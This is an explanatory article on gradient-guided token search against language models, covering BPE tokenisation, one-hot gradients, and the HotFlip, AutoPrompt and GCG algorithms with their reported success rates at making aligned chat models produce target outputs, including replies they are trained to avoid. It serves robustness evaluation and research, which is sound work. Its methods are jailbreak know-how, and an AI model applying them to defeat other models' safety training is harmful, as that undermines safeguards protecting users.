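# Gradient-guided search over tokens: one-hot gradients, soft relaxations and round-trip tokenisation checks

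## Tokens, text and the search problem

Gradient-guided token search is a family of methods for testing language models, which continue a text by predicting what comes next. An evaluator chooses an output, such as a fixed greeting, and a program searches for input that makes the model likely to produce it. The program uses gradients, the same derivatives that guide a network's training, to decide which changes to the input are worth trying. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), which presents a framework with one interface for more than fifteen search algorithms, traces the gradient-based methods back to HotFlip (2018). HotFlip led to GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient, 2023), and most current variants descend from GCG.

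A language model reads text as token IDs, which are whole numbers, so a gradient-guided search can't take a derivative between one ID and the next, such as 411 and 412. The search also returns a list of token IDs, and that list can change when someone converts it to text and sends the text to the model, because the tokeniser may split the text differently.

### From text to tokens

A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, that the model reads as an integer from a fixed vocabulary. A tokeniser converts between text and tokens, and most current models use one built by byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE began in 1994 as a compression scheme. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015), because translation systems of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words that lacked most names, compounds and rare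 words.

The tokeniser first learns a list of merges from a sample of text. The algorithm splits every word into characters and adds a mark at the end of each word. It then counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever that pair occurs, writes the merge down, and counts again. Sennrich and colleagues give a toy run on four words: low, lowest, newer and wider. With a dot for the end-of-word mark, the merges are:

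1. r + · → r·
2. l + o → lo
3. lo + w → low
4. e + r· → er·

Several pairs tie at two occurrences in this small sample, so an implementation also needs a rule for breaking ties. The designer sets the vocabulary size by choosing the number of merges. Here, ten letters, the end mark and four merges make fifteen symbols.

To encode a new word, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "lower", which is not in the sample, starts as l, o, w, e, r, · and the four merges turn it into two tokens, low and er·. The order matters because "abc" becomes ab, c if a + b comes before b + c in the list, and a, bc otherwise. BPE does not look for the longest pieces that fit. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Thinging", an invented word that the tokeniser of GPT-2 (an OpenAI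 model from 2019) splits into T, hing and ing, although its vocabulary also contains Th and inging.

Today's tokenisers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so they can represent any character. Otherwise they follow the same procedure, with tens of thousands of merges. Vieira and colleagues list OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma among the models that use BPE. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same text always gives the same tokens, because the merges always apply in the same order.

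A tokeniser provides two maps. *Encode* turns a text into a token sequence. *Decode* simply looks up the piece of text behind each token and joins the pieces. Encoding a text and then decoding the result gives back the original text, but decoding a token sequence and then encoding the result may not give back the original tokens. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, illustrate this with the word "revolution". Suppose the vocabulary contains the whole word, the pieces re, v, ol and ution, and all single letters. The encoder returns one token, but the four pieces in sequence also decode to "revolution", as do the ten letters. Each text has one canonical sequence, which the tokeniser produces, and a number of alternatives that grows exponentially with the length of the text.

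Token numbers are only labels, so token 411 need not be more like token 412 than like token 9,000. The model therefore starts by replacing each number with a vector. It looks up the vector in an embedding table, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so token 411 becomes row 411. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, the table has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers each, or about 131 million numbers, all learned in training. After the lookup, the model does ordinary arithmetic on vectors, and that arithmetic has derivatives.

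### A request, a suffix and a target

In a chat application, the user's message sits inside a longer input. A system message from the developer and a marker that opens the user's turn typically come before it, and a marker that opens the model's reply comes after it. The user controls only the message. In the most common form of the test, the evaluator keeps a request in that message fixed and adds a suffix, a block of L tokens that the search may change. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues stress in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) that the marker after the message makes the task harder than it looks, because the search never controls the tokens immediately before the reply.

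The target is the output whose probability the search tries to raise. Take the request "Name a colour." and the target "Good morning!", an answer that the model would hardly ever give. Write r for all the fixed parts of the input, s for the suffix, and y₁ to yₘ for the m tokens of the target. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the probability of the whole target is a product:

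p(y | r, s) = p(y₁ | r, s) × p(y₂ | r, s, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | r, s, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the paper that introduced GCG, take the negative logarithm of this product as the loss:

loss(s) = −log p(y | r, s)

The search problem is to find the suffix s with the smallest loss. Suppose the greeting has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.9. The product is 0.009, and the loss, which is its negative natural logarithm, is 4.71. If changing one suffix token moves the probabilities to 0.10, 0.6 and 0.9, the product rises to 0.054 and the loss falls to 2.92. This drop of 1.79 means the target is six times as likely as before.

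Computing this loss takes only one run of the model over the request, suffix and target, because every factor in the product is conditioned on the target's own earlier tokens. Checking that the model actually writes the greeting means generating the reply token by token. If the loss is below 0.69, however, the product exceeds one half, and so does every factor. A model that always picks its most likely next token will then write the whole target, whereas above 0.69 it may or may not.

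Ben-Tov and Sharif state the problem more generally. The editable block can appear anywhere in the input, the loss can sum over many requests so that one block must work for all of them, and an extra term can reward fluent text. Even the simplest case, a fixed request with an editable suffix, is hard to solve.

With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰ possible suffixes, or about 10⁹⁰. There are fewer distinct texts, since many token sequences decode to the same text, and a search needs only one suffix that works, but there are still far too many to try them all. The number grows with the vocabulary. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, cite about 65,000 tokens for one of their models, which gives about 10⁹⁶ possible suffixes for 20 positions.

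A search that changes a suffix one token at a time still has 640,000 possible swaps at each step, because each of the 20 positions can take any of 32,000 tokens (counting the 20 swaps that put back the token already there). To rank them all exactly, an evaluator would have to run the model 640,000 times, then do the same for the next suffix. In the experiments of Zou and colleagues, GCG scored 512 candidates at each of 500 steps. The whole run therefore covered 256,000 candidates, fewer than half the possible swaps for a single suffix, so the search depends heavily on how it chooses which swaps to score.

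### Why tokens have no slope between them

Gradient descent, the usual method for optimisation problems in machine learning, can't be applied directly to tokens because they are discrete. It uses the derivative of the loss, which measures how fast the loss changes as the input moves by a vanishingly small amount, to move the input a little way downhill. But there is no token 411.3, and the loss is defined only for sequences of whole tokens. An evaluator can compute the difference in loss between two suffixes by running the model once on each, but there are no points between them at which to take a derivative.

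The loss varies smoothly with the embedding vectors, so a search can follow its gradient downhill. But the embedding table contains only 32,000 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a small step away from one of them nearly always ends at a vector that belongs to no token. The nearest other token's vector may be far away, in a direction that has little to do with the step, and the loss there can be higher than at the start.

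Digital images are, strictly speaking, discrete too, since each colour channel of a pixel usually takes one of 256 levels. But the levels are ordered and close together, so an optimiser can treat them as continuous, follow the gradient, and round at the end, with rounding changing no value by more than half a level. Geisler and colleagues call images an approximately continuous domain for this reason. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that automated searches against image classifiers consistently found worst-case inputs, and did so better than people could.

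Carlini and colleagues searched over both pixels and tokens. Against open models that accept pictures as well as text, they adjusted the pixels by gradient for at most 500 steps, and in every trial the model produced the phrase they wanted, one that a well-behaved assistant avoids. One of these systems, Mini GPT-4, passes its pictures to the chat model Vicuna. When they attacked Vicuna through text alone, with 30 tokens to edit, the better of their two search methods succeeded in at most 8% of cases. Smoothness probably explains only part of this gap, because a picture also gives the search far more to work with. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 300 bits, while a picture of 224 by 224 pixels carries about 1.2 million. Zou and colleagues likewise blame both the small effective dimension of token inputs and the difficulty of searching among them.

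### What evaluators want from a search

Carlini and colleagues give two reasons for running these searches. First, real adversaries exist, and developers want to find their inputs before they do. Second, developers can learn how a system behaves at its worst, whether or not anyone is attacking it, as an engineer might test a self-driving car in situations that no one would stage on purpose. Ben-Tov and Sharif add uses that involve no adversary, such as checking whether a model has memorised its training text, probing its internal workings, and recovering a prompt that would generate a given picture.

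In all of these searches, finding a working suffix proves that one exists, but finding none may mean either that the model is robust or that the search is weak. Carlini and colleagues built harmless test cases to distinguish the two. They took snippets from Wikipedia and tried up to a million different contexts in front of each, looking for continuations that GPT-2 rarely produces. For example, the model almost always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but if an opening bracket stands before the name, it may close the bracket instead. The rare continuation became the target, so every test had at least one solution. Of the two search methods they tried, ARCA solved 11.1% of the tests and GBDA 3.1%, so an evaluator who relied on ARCA would have wrongly declared the model robust in almost nine out of ten tests. With ten times as many tokens to edit, the success rates rose only to 30.6% and 9.5%.

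Those methods date from early 2023, and GCG, which appeared later that year, was much stronger. But Rando and colleagues argue that the problem persists. They say discrete optimisation is still so inefficient that it comes close to random search, and that human experts still find worse failures than automated methods do. If they are right, a low success rate for an automated search is weak evidence about a model's worst case.

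How much a hit proves depends on what the evaluator was able to feed into the model. There are three kinds of access.

**Access to embeddings.** The evaluator skips the embedding table and supplies vectors directly, which requires having the model's weights on their own machine. Gradient descent then works without the problems described above, but the vectors it finds may not correspond to any tokens. Geisler and colleagues observe that good token sequences are much harder to find than good unconstrained vectors.

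An evaluator with access to token numbers supplies a list of integers and bypasses only the encoder. GCG and many other searches work at this level, usually on open-weight models, where gradients are also available.

Hosted models normally give evaluators **access to text only**. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for robustness research, describes services that accept strings, and often only chat messages, which they combine with their own markers and encode where the user can't see. Evaluators get no gradients, so they commonly run the search on an open model and then send the resulting text to the hosted one.

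Each kind of access permits everything the next one does, and more. Any text can be converted to a token sequence, and any token sequence to a sequence of vectors, but most vectors match no token and many token sequences match no text that a user could type. A hit at the level of text therefore also counts at the other two levels. A hit at the level of token numbers, found on the evaluator's own machine, shows what a user could do only if some typed message produces exactly those tokens. *AdversariaLLM* reports that searches find some sequences that no typed message can produce.

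## What a one-hot gradient measures

An evaluator who has a model's weights can estimate the effect of each of the 640,000 single-token swaps from one gradient. The program treats the embedding lookup as a multiplication because a lookup by number has no derivative.

### From the lookup to a table of scores

A one-hot vector is as long as the vocabulary, with a one at the chosen token and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the program multiplies each row of the embedding table by the matching entry of this vector and adds up the results. For token 411, every row except row 411 is multiplied by zero, so the sum is exactly the vector that the lookup would have returned. Written out for a vocabulary of V tokens, with E_v for the row of token v and x_v for its entry in the one-hot vector, the embedding is

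e = x₁E₁ + x₂E₂ + … + x_V E_V

This formula still works when the entries are not zeros and ones. If x_v grows by a tiny amount h, the embedding moves by h times E_v. Write ∇ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding. The loss then changes by h times the dot product of E_v and ∇ (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the products). So the derivative of the loss with respect to x_v is

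g_v = E_v · ∇

The list of these derivatives, one for each token in the vocabulary, is the one-hot gradient at that position.

Backpropagation computes ∇ for every input position in one backward pass. Multiplying the results by the embedding table gives all the scores. For 20 positions and the Llama 2 table of 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, this step takes about 2.6 billion multiplications, fewer than the 7-billion-parameter model needs to read a single token. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses the same approach to estimate how much each token of an answer adds to the grade that a reward model gives it. The estimate needs one backward pass for the whole answer, instead of the one forward pass per token that the exact method needs.

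Some programs work directly with ∇ and the embeddings, without forming a one-hot vector. The formula for g_v shows that this produces the same numbers as the one-hot gradient. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, describe the direct method as more accurate, but any difference in results must come from elsewhere in the search.

### What a swap changes

Replacing token a with token b lowers a's entry from one to zero and raises b's entry from zero to one. If the loss were a straight line in these entries, the swap would change it by

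g_b − g_a = (E_b − E_a) · ∇

For a real model, the one-hot gradient gives only a first-order estimate of how swapping a token changes the loss, because it extends the slope at the current token all the way to the new one. A negative estimate is good because the search tries to lower the loss.

Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens, red, green and blue, and a suffix of two positions that both hold red. Suppose the backward pass gives these scores:

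| Position | g for red (current) | g for green | g for blue | Estimated change with green | Estimated change with blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −6 | −4 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

A search that compares swaps at different positions has to subtract g_a, the current token's score, from each candidate's score. Green at position 1 has the lowest score in the table, −6, but swapping it in should lower the loss by only 1, because the current token, red, already scores −5. Swapping in blue at position 2 should lower the loss by 3. A search within one position can skip the subtraction, because it shifts every candidate's score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

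Published methods differ on whether they subtract the current token's term, depending on whether the position is already fixed. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), which alters a model's written reasoning so that other models learn less from copying it, subtracts the term because its search chooses the position and the new token together. AutoPrompt, a 2020 method for finding prompts automatically, does not subtract it. *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) describes AutoPrompt as picking a position at random and then ranking the vocabulary by E_v · ∇. *CamoDocs* (2026), which plants documents in systems that look up text before they answer, also drops the term once the position is fixed.

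The scores at one position can all be high or low together. A swap subtracts one from one entry of the one-hot vector and adds one to another, so the entries always sum to one. The one-hot gradient also measures the effect of increasing all entries at once, which no swap does, and this adds the same amount to every score at that position. In a language model, that amount is the dot product of ∇ and the average embedding.

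Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, studied the part of the gradient shared by all letters at a position, using networks that read DNA as one-hot vectors over four letters. The entries at each position sum to one in every training input, so the network's behaviour on inputs with other sums is arbitrary. In one of their networks, the gradient at 20–40% of positions pointed more than 30 degrees away from the directions that swaps can take. They removed the shared part by subtracting the average score at each position, which made their maps of important letters more accurate. This correction doesn't change g_b − g_a, because the shared part cancels in the difference.

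### HotFlip

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced the estimate to text research in *HotFlip*. They tested it on a classifier that reads text character by character and sorts news items into four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. They wanted to raise the loss on the correct class, so they looked for the largest g_b − g_a, whereas a token search looks for the smallest. They represent a flip from character a to character b as a vector with −1 at a, +1 at b and zeros elsewhere, and take the slope of the loss along that vector. One forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the best flip anywhere in the text. In one news item, changing the last letter of "mood" moved the classifier from "world" with 57% confidence to "science and technology" with 95%.

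An insertion or deletion shifts the rest of the word, so Ebrahimi and colleagues treat it as a flip at each position that changes. A vector that combines N flips tends to have a larger slope than the vector for one flip simply because it is longer, so they divide the slope by the vector's length, √(2N), before comparing edits.

To change several characters, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions and extends each by one flip per step. It scores a sequence of flips by summing their estimated effects on the loss, computing each estimate on the text produced by the earlier flips. With a beam of width b and r flips, this takes about b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. For a text of 200 characters, a beam of 10 and 20 flips, the search takes about 200 forward and 200 backward passes. With an alphabet of 96 characters, computing the exact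 loss of every flip instead would take nearly four million forward passes.

With a beam of 10 and a limit of a tenth of the characters changed, the search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the items, even when the wrong answer had to reach a confidence of 0.9. When a confidence of 0.5 was enough, the search changed 4.18% of the characters on average. A greedy search, which keeps only one partial solution, did worse.

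HotFlip was also fast enough to generate adversarial examples for training. To save more time, Ebrahimi and colleagues made the best r flips at once, using a single backward pass. Training on these examples cut the success rate of the full beam search from 98.16% to 69.32%. They attribute the classifier's remaining errors mainly to its having been trained against a weaker search than the beam search used to test it.

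Adding up estimates for single flips can miss two changes that work only as a pair, because each alone may look useless or harmful. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) illustrates this with the double negative. HotFlip recomputes the gradient after every flip, so it can find the second change once the first is in place, but only if the first scored well enough to stay in the beam.

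### A local slope and a long jump

The estimate can be badly wrong even for a single swap. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) note in *White-to-Black* that it "is not guaranteed to be correct", and their version of HotFlip runs the model on many of the flips the gradient proposes.

A model with one-dimensional embeddings is enough to show the problem. Let the loss be (e − 1)², and let the current token lie at e = 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. The estimated change for a token at e is then −2e, while the true change is (e − 1)² − 1. Three other tokens lie at 0.2, 1 and 3:

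| New token at | Estimated change | True change | Error | Error relative to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.36 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −6 | +3 | 9 | 1.5 |

A search that follows the gradient picks the token at 3, which raises the loss from 1 to 4, even though the token at 1 would reduce it to zero. The slope correctly shows that the loss falls to the right of the current token, but not where it starts to rise again. Because the gradient's estimate is a straight line, the token farthest to the right always looks best. Dividing each estimate by the length of the jump, as HotFlip does for insertions, would not help, because it gives −2 for all three tokens.

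Ordinary gradient descent handles curved losses by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. A token swap can't be broken into smaller steps, because it moves the embedding all the way from E_a to E_b. That distance is fixed for each pair of tokens and varies between pairs, but one-hot vectors don't reflect the variation, since any two distinct ones are exactly √2 apart.

The error in the example is the square of the jump. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give the general formula. They study attribution patching, a method for finding out which parts of a network produce a behaviour. It estimates the effect of replacing an internal vector of the network, where a token search replaces an input vector, but the estimate is the same slope times the same kind of jump. For a jump δ, its error is

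½ δᵀHδ + a remainder

H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes. The remainder grows with the cube of the jump. In the example, H is 2 and the remainder is zero, so only δ² is left. Zhang and Wang judge an estimate by the size of the first term relative to the estimate, which the last column of the table shows. They warn that when this ratio is near 1, the curvature can even change the sign.

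In language models, Zhang and Wang trace most of this curvature to the layers after the replaced vector. The curvature from those layers was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the replaced component, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so an evaluator can't tell from the first layers alone which estimates to trust. Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by computing the curvature along the jump, which takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. This correction isn't worthwhile for token swaps, because each swap is a different jump and a single forward pass gives its exact loss.

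Estimates can also be far too small. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on attribution patching, identifies two causes. The first is the softmax in the attention layers, which turns scores into weights that sum to one. When one score is far above the others, its weight is almost exactly one and barely responds to small changes in the score. Suppose there are only two scores, one leads by 10, and a token swap makes them equal. The leader's weight falls from 0.99995 to 0.5, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a fall of only 0.0005. A search guided by the gradient would probably pass over this swap, however much it helped.

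The other cause is cancellation. A change can affect the output by several routes through the network, and their effects may nearly cancel. If one route adds 10 and another subtracts 9, the true effect is 1, but overestimating the second by 10% gives an estimate of 0.1.

Wu and colleagues searched for glitch tokens, which a model fails to repeat when asked, and tested whether gradient estimates are better for nearby tokens. Their program uses the gradient to estimate how uncertain the model would be about each token, but only for the 32 tokens whose embeddings are closest to the current one. When they widened this neighbourhood, the program generally found fewer glitch tokens among the first 1,000 it tested. They conclude that the estimate gets worse with distance. That is plausible, but earlier work had found that glitch tokens cluster in embedding space, so staying close to the last one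 may help even if the estimates are no better there.

### A slope of which function?

The discrete problem has no derivative, so the one-hot gradient is the derivative of a different function, which accepts any real numbers as entries and equals the loss whenever the entries form one-hot vectors. Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Oops I Took A Gradient* that many continuous functions can fit the same discrete problem. For example, suppose a loss is defined only at x = 0, where it is 0, and at x = 1, where it is 1. Both x and x² fit it. At x = 0, the slope of x is 1, which predicts the change in loss exactly, while the slope of x² is 0, which predicts no change.

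Grathwohl and colleagues use such gradients to draw random samples from discrete distributions, and they prove a lower bound on efficiency that depends on the choice of function. If L limits how fast the gradient changes and D is the longest permitted jump, their sampler is at least exp(−½LD²) times as efficient per step as one that computes every change exactly. For a lattice of weakly interacting magnets, where L is 0.8 and D is 1, this guarantees 67% of the efficiency. If L were ten times as large, the guarantee would fall to 2%. They recommend choosing the function whose gradient changes most slowly. An evaluator who takes the gradient from a finished language model as it stands cannot choose the function. Training fitted that model to whole tokens, so its slope between them is a by-product.

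*Efficient Informed Proposals for Discrete Distributions via Newton's Series Approximation* (Xiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses the multilinear extension, a function whose slopes give the exact change in loss from swapping a token. For a single position, this function is the average of the tokens' losses, weighted by the entries of the vector. In the one-dimensional example, the tokens at 0, 1 and 3 have losses of 1, 0 and 4. These losses are the slopes, and subtracting the current token's loss of 1 gives the true changes, −1 and +3. But a program can't write this function down without already knowing the loss of every token at every position, and the gradient was meant to avoid computing those losses.

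Scoring every substitution exactly may be feasible with a small alphabet. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* calls exact scoring the gold standard for RNA, where each position has only three alternatives, though the computation required was still reason to try gradients. Grathwohl and colleagues use the gradient-based estimate only to propose a move, then compute the exact change for that move before accepting it.

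## Proposing by gradient, choosing by exact loss

Most gradient-guided token searches use the gradient only to suggest swaps. At each step, the program uses the gradient to make a shortlist, runs the model on candidates from it, and keeps the one with the lowest exact loss. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so using the gradient to estimate the effect of all 640,000 swaps takes about as much computation as scoring three candidates exactly. A search that scores 512 candidates per step spends more than 99% of its computation on exact losses.

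Exact scoring can correct mistakes in the gradient's ranking. In the one-dimensional example, the loss is (e − 1)² and the current token lies at 0. The gradient ranks the token at 3 first and the token at 1 second, so a shortlist of two contains both. The token at 3 has an exact loss of 4, the highest in the vocabulary, while the token at 1 has the lowest, 0, so the program picks the token at 1.

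With a shortlist of one, the program would have to move to the token at 3. The slope there is 4, so the estimated change for going back to 0 is −12, the lowest available. The search would jump between 0 and 3 forever and never choose the token at 1.

Exact scoring can't choose a token that isn't on the shortlist. Suppose the vocabulary also has tokens at 4 and 5. From 0, these have the best estimates, so they fill a shortlist of two, but their exact losses are 9 and 16. The shortlist would need four places to include the token at 1.

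The length of the shortlist, usually written k, therefore determines how much the gradient influences the search. If k equals the size of the vocabulary, the gradient has no influence. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) sets k to 1 in a toy setting with only two tokens, because a shortlist of two would contain the whole vocabulary. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a shortlist of 256 keeps 0.8% of the tokens.

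### AutoPrompt

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used this kind of search in *AutoPrompt* to find out what language models already know. They worked with BERT and RoBERTa, two models trained to fill in blanks in text. To test whether a model can tell a good film review from a bad one, they added a few tokens and a blank after the review and looked at which words the model would put in the blank. Words such as "marvelous" counted towards a positive verdict. The added tokens, called trigger tokens, are the same for every review, and the search looks for ones that make the correct verdict likely across many reviews.

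At each step, the program works on one trigger position:

1. It computes the gradient on a batch of training examples and lists the k tokens with the best estimates.
2. It puts each of these tokens in turn into the prompt and computes the true probability of the correct verdicts, which takes k forward passes.
3. It keeps the token with the highest probability and goes on to the next step.

For the film reviews, Shin and colleagues tried shortlists of 10 and 100 tokens. They computed the gradient on one batch and scored the candidates on another, so a token that suited only the first batch had no advantage in the scoring. They also tested the prompt from each step on further data and returned the best one from the whole run, even if it was not the last.

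The best prompt for RoBERTa put the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. With it, the model classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt that Shin and colleagues wrote by hand. For BERT, the search raised accuracy from 63.2% to 82.3%. On tests of factual knowledge, the model's first guess was right in 43.3% of cases, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier method that used a single prompt.

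### GCG

Zou and colleagues describe GCG as a simple extension of AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt commits itself to one position before it scores any candidates, while GCG considers every position of the suffix at every step. With the settings from their experiments, one step on a 20-token suffix goes as follows:

1. Compute the loss of the current suffix and, with one backward pass, the one-hot gradient at all 20 positions.
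2. At each position, list the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient entries. This gives 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 of these swaps at random, by picking a position and then a token from that position's list. Each candidate is the current suffix with one token changed.
4. Run the model on the candidates to get their exact losses.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new suffix.

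The program repeats this for 500 steps. Common implementations also discard candidates whose tokens would change when decoded and re-encoded. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the same basic loop three years later.

GCG makes a separate list of swaps for each position, comparing gradient entries only within that position. It uses the exact losses to choose which position to change. Each position therefore gets an equal share of the candidates on average, even if no swap there would lower the loss.

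Scoring a random sample of the swaps reduces computation, since scoring all 5,120 would take ten times as many forward passes. Scoring only the 512 swaps with the best estimates would save just as much, but the search would then depend much more on the gradient's ranking. In a random draw, the token in 256th place on a list is as likely to be chosen as the token in first place.

Step 5 also doesn't require the loss to fall. If all 512 candidates are worse than the current suffix, GCG moves to the least bad of them. This can take the search out of a dead end, but the search may also end with a worse suffix than one it found earlier, so a program should store the best suffix it has seen. Other versions are stricter. The AutoPrompt implementation in *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* ignores every candidate that doesn't improve the loss, and the version of GCG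 in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* keeps its current prompt when no candidate is better. In the one-dimensional example with a shortlist of one, the strict rule would leave the search at 0 permanently. A random draw makes the strict rule less risky, because the next step tries different swaps from the same suffix.

### One position or all of them

Both methods can score the same number of candidates per step, so it isn't obvious why the choice of position should matter so much. If exactly one of the 5,120 shortlisted swaps were useful, scoring 256 different swaps would find it 5% of the time, whether they came from one position or from all 20.

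The two methods give different results when useful swaps are concentrated at a few positions. Suppose ten swaps would lower the loss, five at each of two positions. A program that picks one position at random and scores its whole list finds useful swaps in only 10% of steps. In those steps it finds five, but it can use only one. A program that makes 256 random draws across all positions finds at least one useful swap in about 39% of steps, and with 512 draws in about 63%.

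In a language model, useful swaps seem likely to cluster at certain positions. The tokens of a suffix differ in how strongly they affect the reply, and a position that already holds a helpful token may have no better alternative. If useful swaps were spread evenly, choosing one position in advance would hurt the search much less.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues compared the two methods, along with PEZ and GBDA, which search over mixtures of tokens. In the harder test, the model had to write a given target text word for word. They used 100 targets from a collection with an average length of 16 tokens. In the easier test, also with 100 cases, any reply of the wanted kind counted as a success. Each method could edit 20 tokens and ran for 500 steps. The table gives the success rates in per cent on Vicuna and the chat version of Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters.

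| Method | Exact target, Vicuna | Exact target, Llama 2 | Any suitable reply, Vicuna | Any suitable reply, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88 | 57 | 99 | 56 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 3 | 95 | 45 |
| PEZ | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| GBDA | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

GCG did far better than AutoPrompt on the exact targets. AutoPrompt did almost as well on the easier test with Vicuna, so an evaluator who ran only that test would have thought the two methods about equally good. When a single suffix had to work for many requests, the gap returned with Llama 2. On 100 requests not used in the search, GCG reached 84% and AutoPrompt 35% with Llama 2, while both reached 98% with Vicuna.

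Zou and colleagues attribute GCG's lead over AutoPrompt to its search across all positions, and note that both methods used a batch of 512 candidates and a shortlist of 256. But those settings favour GCG. AutoPrompt searches one position at a time, so a shortlist of 256 gives it only 256 different swaps, and at least half of its 512 candidates must be duplicates. GCG draws its batch from 5,120 swaps, so about 487 of its 512 candidates will be different. AutoPrompt might have done somewhat better with a longer shortlist, though the clustering example suggests it would still have been behind.

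These results are from 2023, on models of that time. They explain why GCG displaced its predecessors, but they don't separate the gradient's contribution from that of the 512 exact losses, because GCG and AutoPrompt use both.

### How much does the gradient contribute?

*Faster-GCG* (2024) compared the gradient's ranking of shortlisted tokens with their ranking by exact loss, using a suffix of one token and a shortlist of 64, at every tenth step of a 100-step search. The concordance coefficient, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.044. Penalising tokens whose embeddings lay far from the current token's raised it to 0.285, as one would expect if large moves in embedding space cause much of the error.

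So the order within the shortlist is close to arbitrary. The gradient may still be useful for choosing the shortlist, which leaves out more than 99% of the vocabulary, because a ranking that fails to order the top 64 tokens can still separate them from thousands of worse ones.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) examined this more closely in *ADAPT*, which used GCG to find short texts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Google's Gemma 2 2B for interpretability research. At each step of stored searches, they drew 64 new swaps from the top 1,024 tokens at a position and recorded which ones increased the activation. Helpful swaps were almost equally common at all ranks, but the large gains came disproportionately from the top ranks. GCG keeps only the best candidate from each step, so a few large gains help it more than many small ones, and a noisy ranking of this kind can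 still speed it up.

When Cardoso and colleagues instead drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, the helpful ones had good gradient ranks more often than expected by chance. But the gradient consistently missed some helpful tokens. Many of the helpful swaps suggested by the model's own next-token predictions were at the very bottom of the gradient's ranking, and these were mostly punctuation and formatting. A search that takes all its candidates from the gradient would hardly ever try them.

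ADAPT starts from texts found by a beam search, then takes half its swaps from the gradient and half from the model's predictions. In its developers' tests, it beat GCG on 70.4% of 486 features. GCG beat BEAST, which builds its text from the model's predictions without using gradients, on only 56.4%.

### Random swaps with exact scoring

A more direct test replaces the gradient's shortlist with random swaps and keeps the exact scoring. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) includes this test among its experiments on Llama 3 8B, though its main subject is the objective. Standard GCG scores a candidate by the probability of one fixed target text. Geisler and colleagues instead let the model write replies, had a second model grade them, and scored a candidate by whether it made highly graded replies more likely and poorly graded ones less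 likely.

A search can use the old or new objective for its gradient, and either one for its exact scoring. Geisler and colleagues tried the combinations and added random swaps as a third source of candidates. Random swaps were the worst source under either scoring objective, so they conclude that the gradient is "somewhat informative". But random swaps scored with the new objective still beat standard GCG, which uses the gradient, by a large margin. The old objective's gradient also worked well with the new objective's scoring. In this experiment, the rule for choosing among candidates mattered more than their source.

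The size of that effect should be read with caution because the grader that scored the candidates also decided whether a search had succeeded. The new objective therefore directly optimised what the test measured, while the fixed target text was only a stand-in for it. The combinations were also run on just 50 test cases, once each, so a success rate of 35% has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points. The new objective's advantage is too large for chance to explain, since it raised GCG's success rate on this model from 35% to 73% on the full set of 200 cases. Small differences between sources of candidates would be much harder to establish with only 50 cases.

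Geisler and colleagues suspect that the source mattered so little because the search was wide. Their program scored 512 candidates per step and assigned them to the 20 positions in turn, so each position received 25 or 26. Such a varied set is likely to contain a good candidate even if the gradient is poor.

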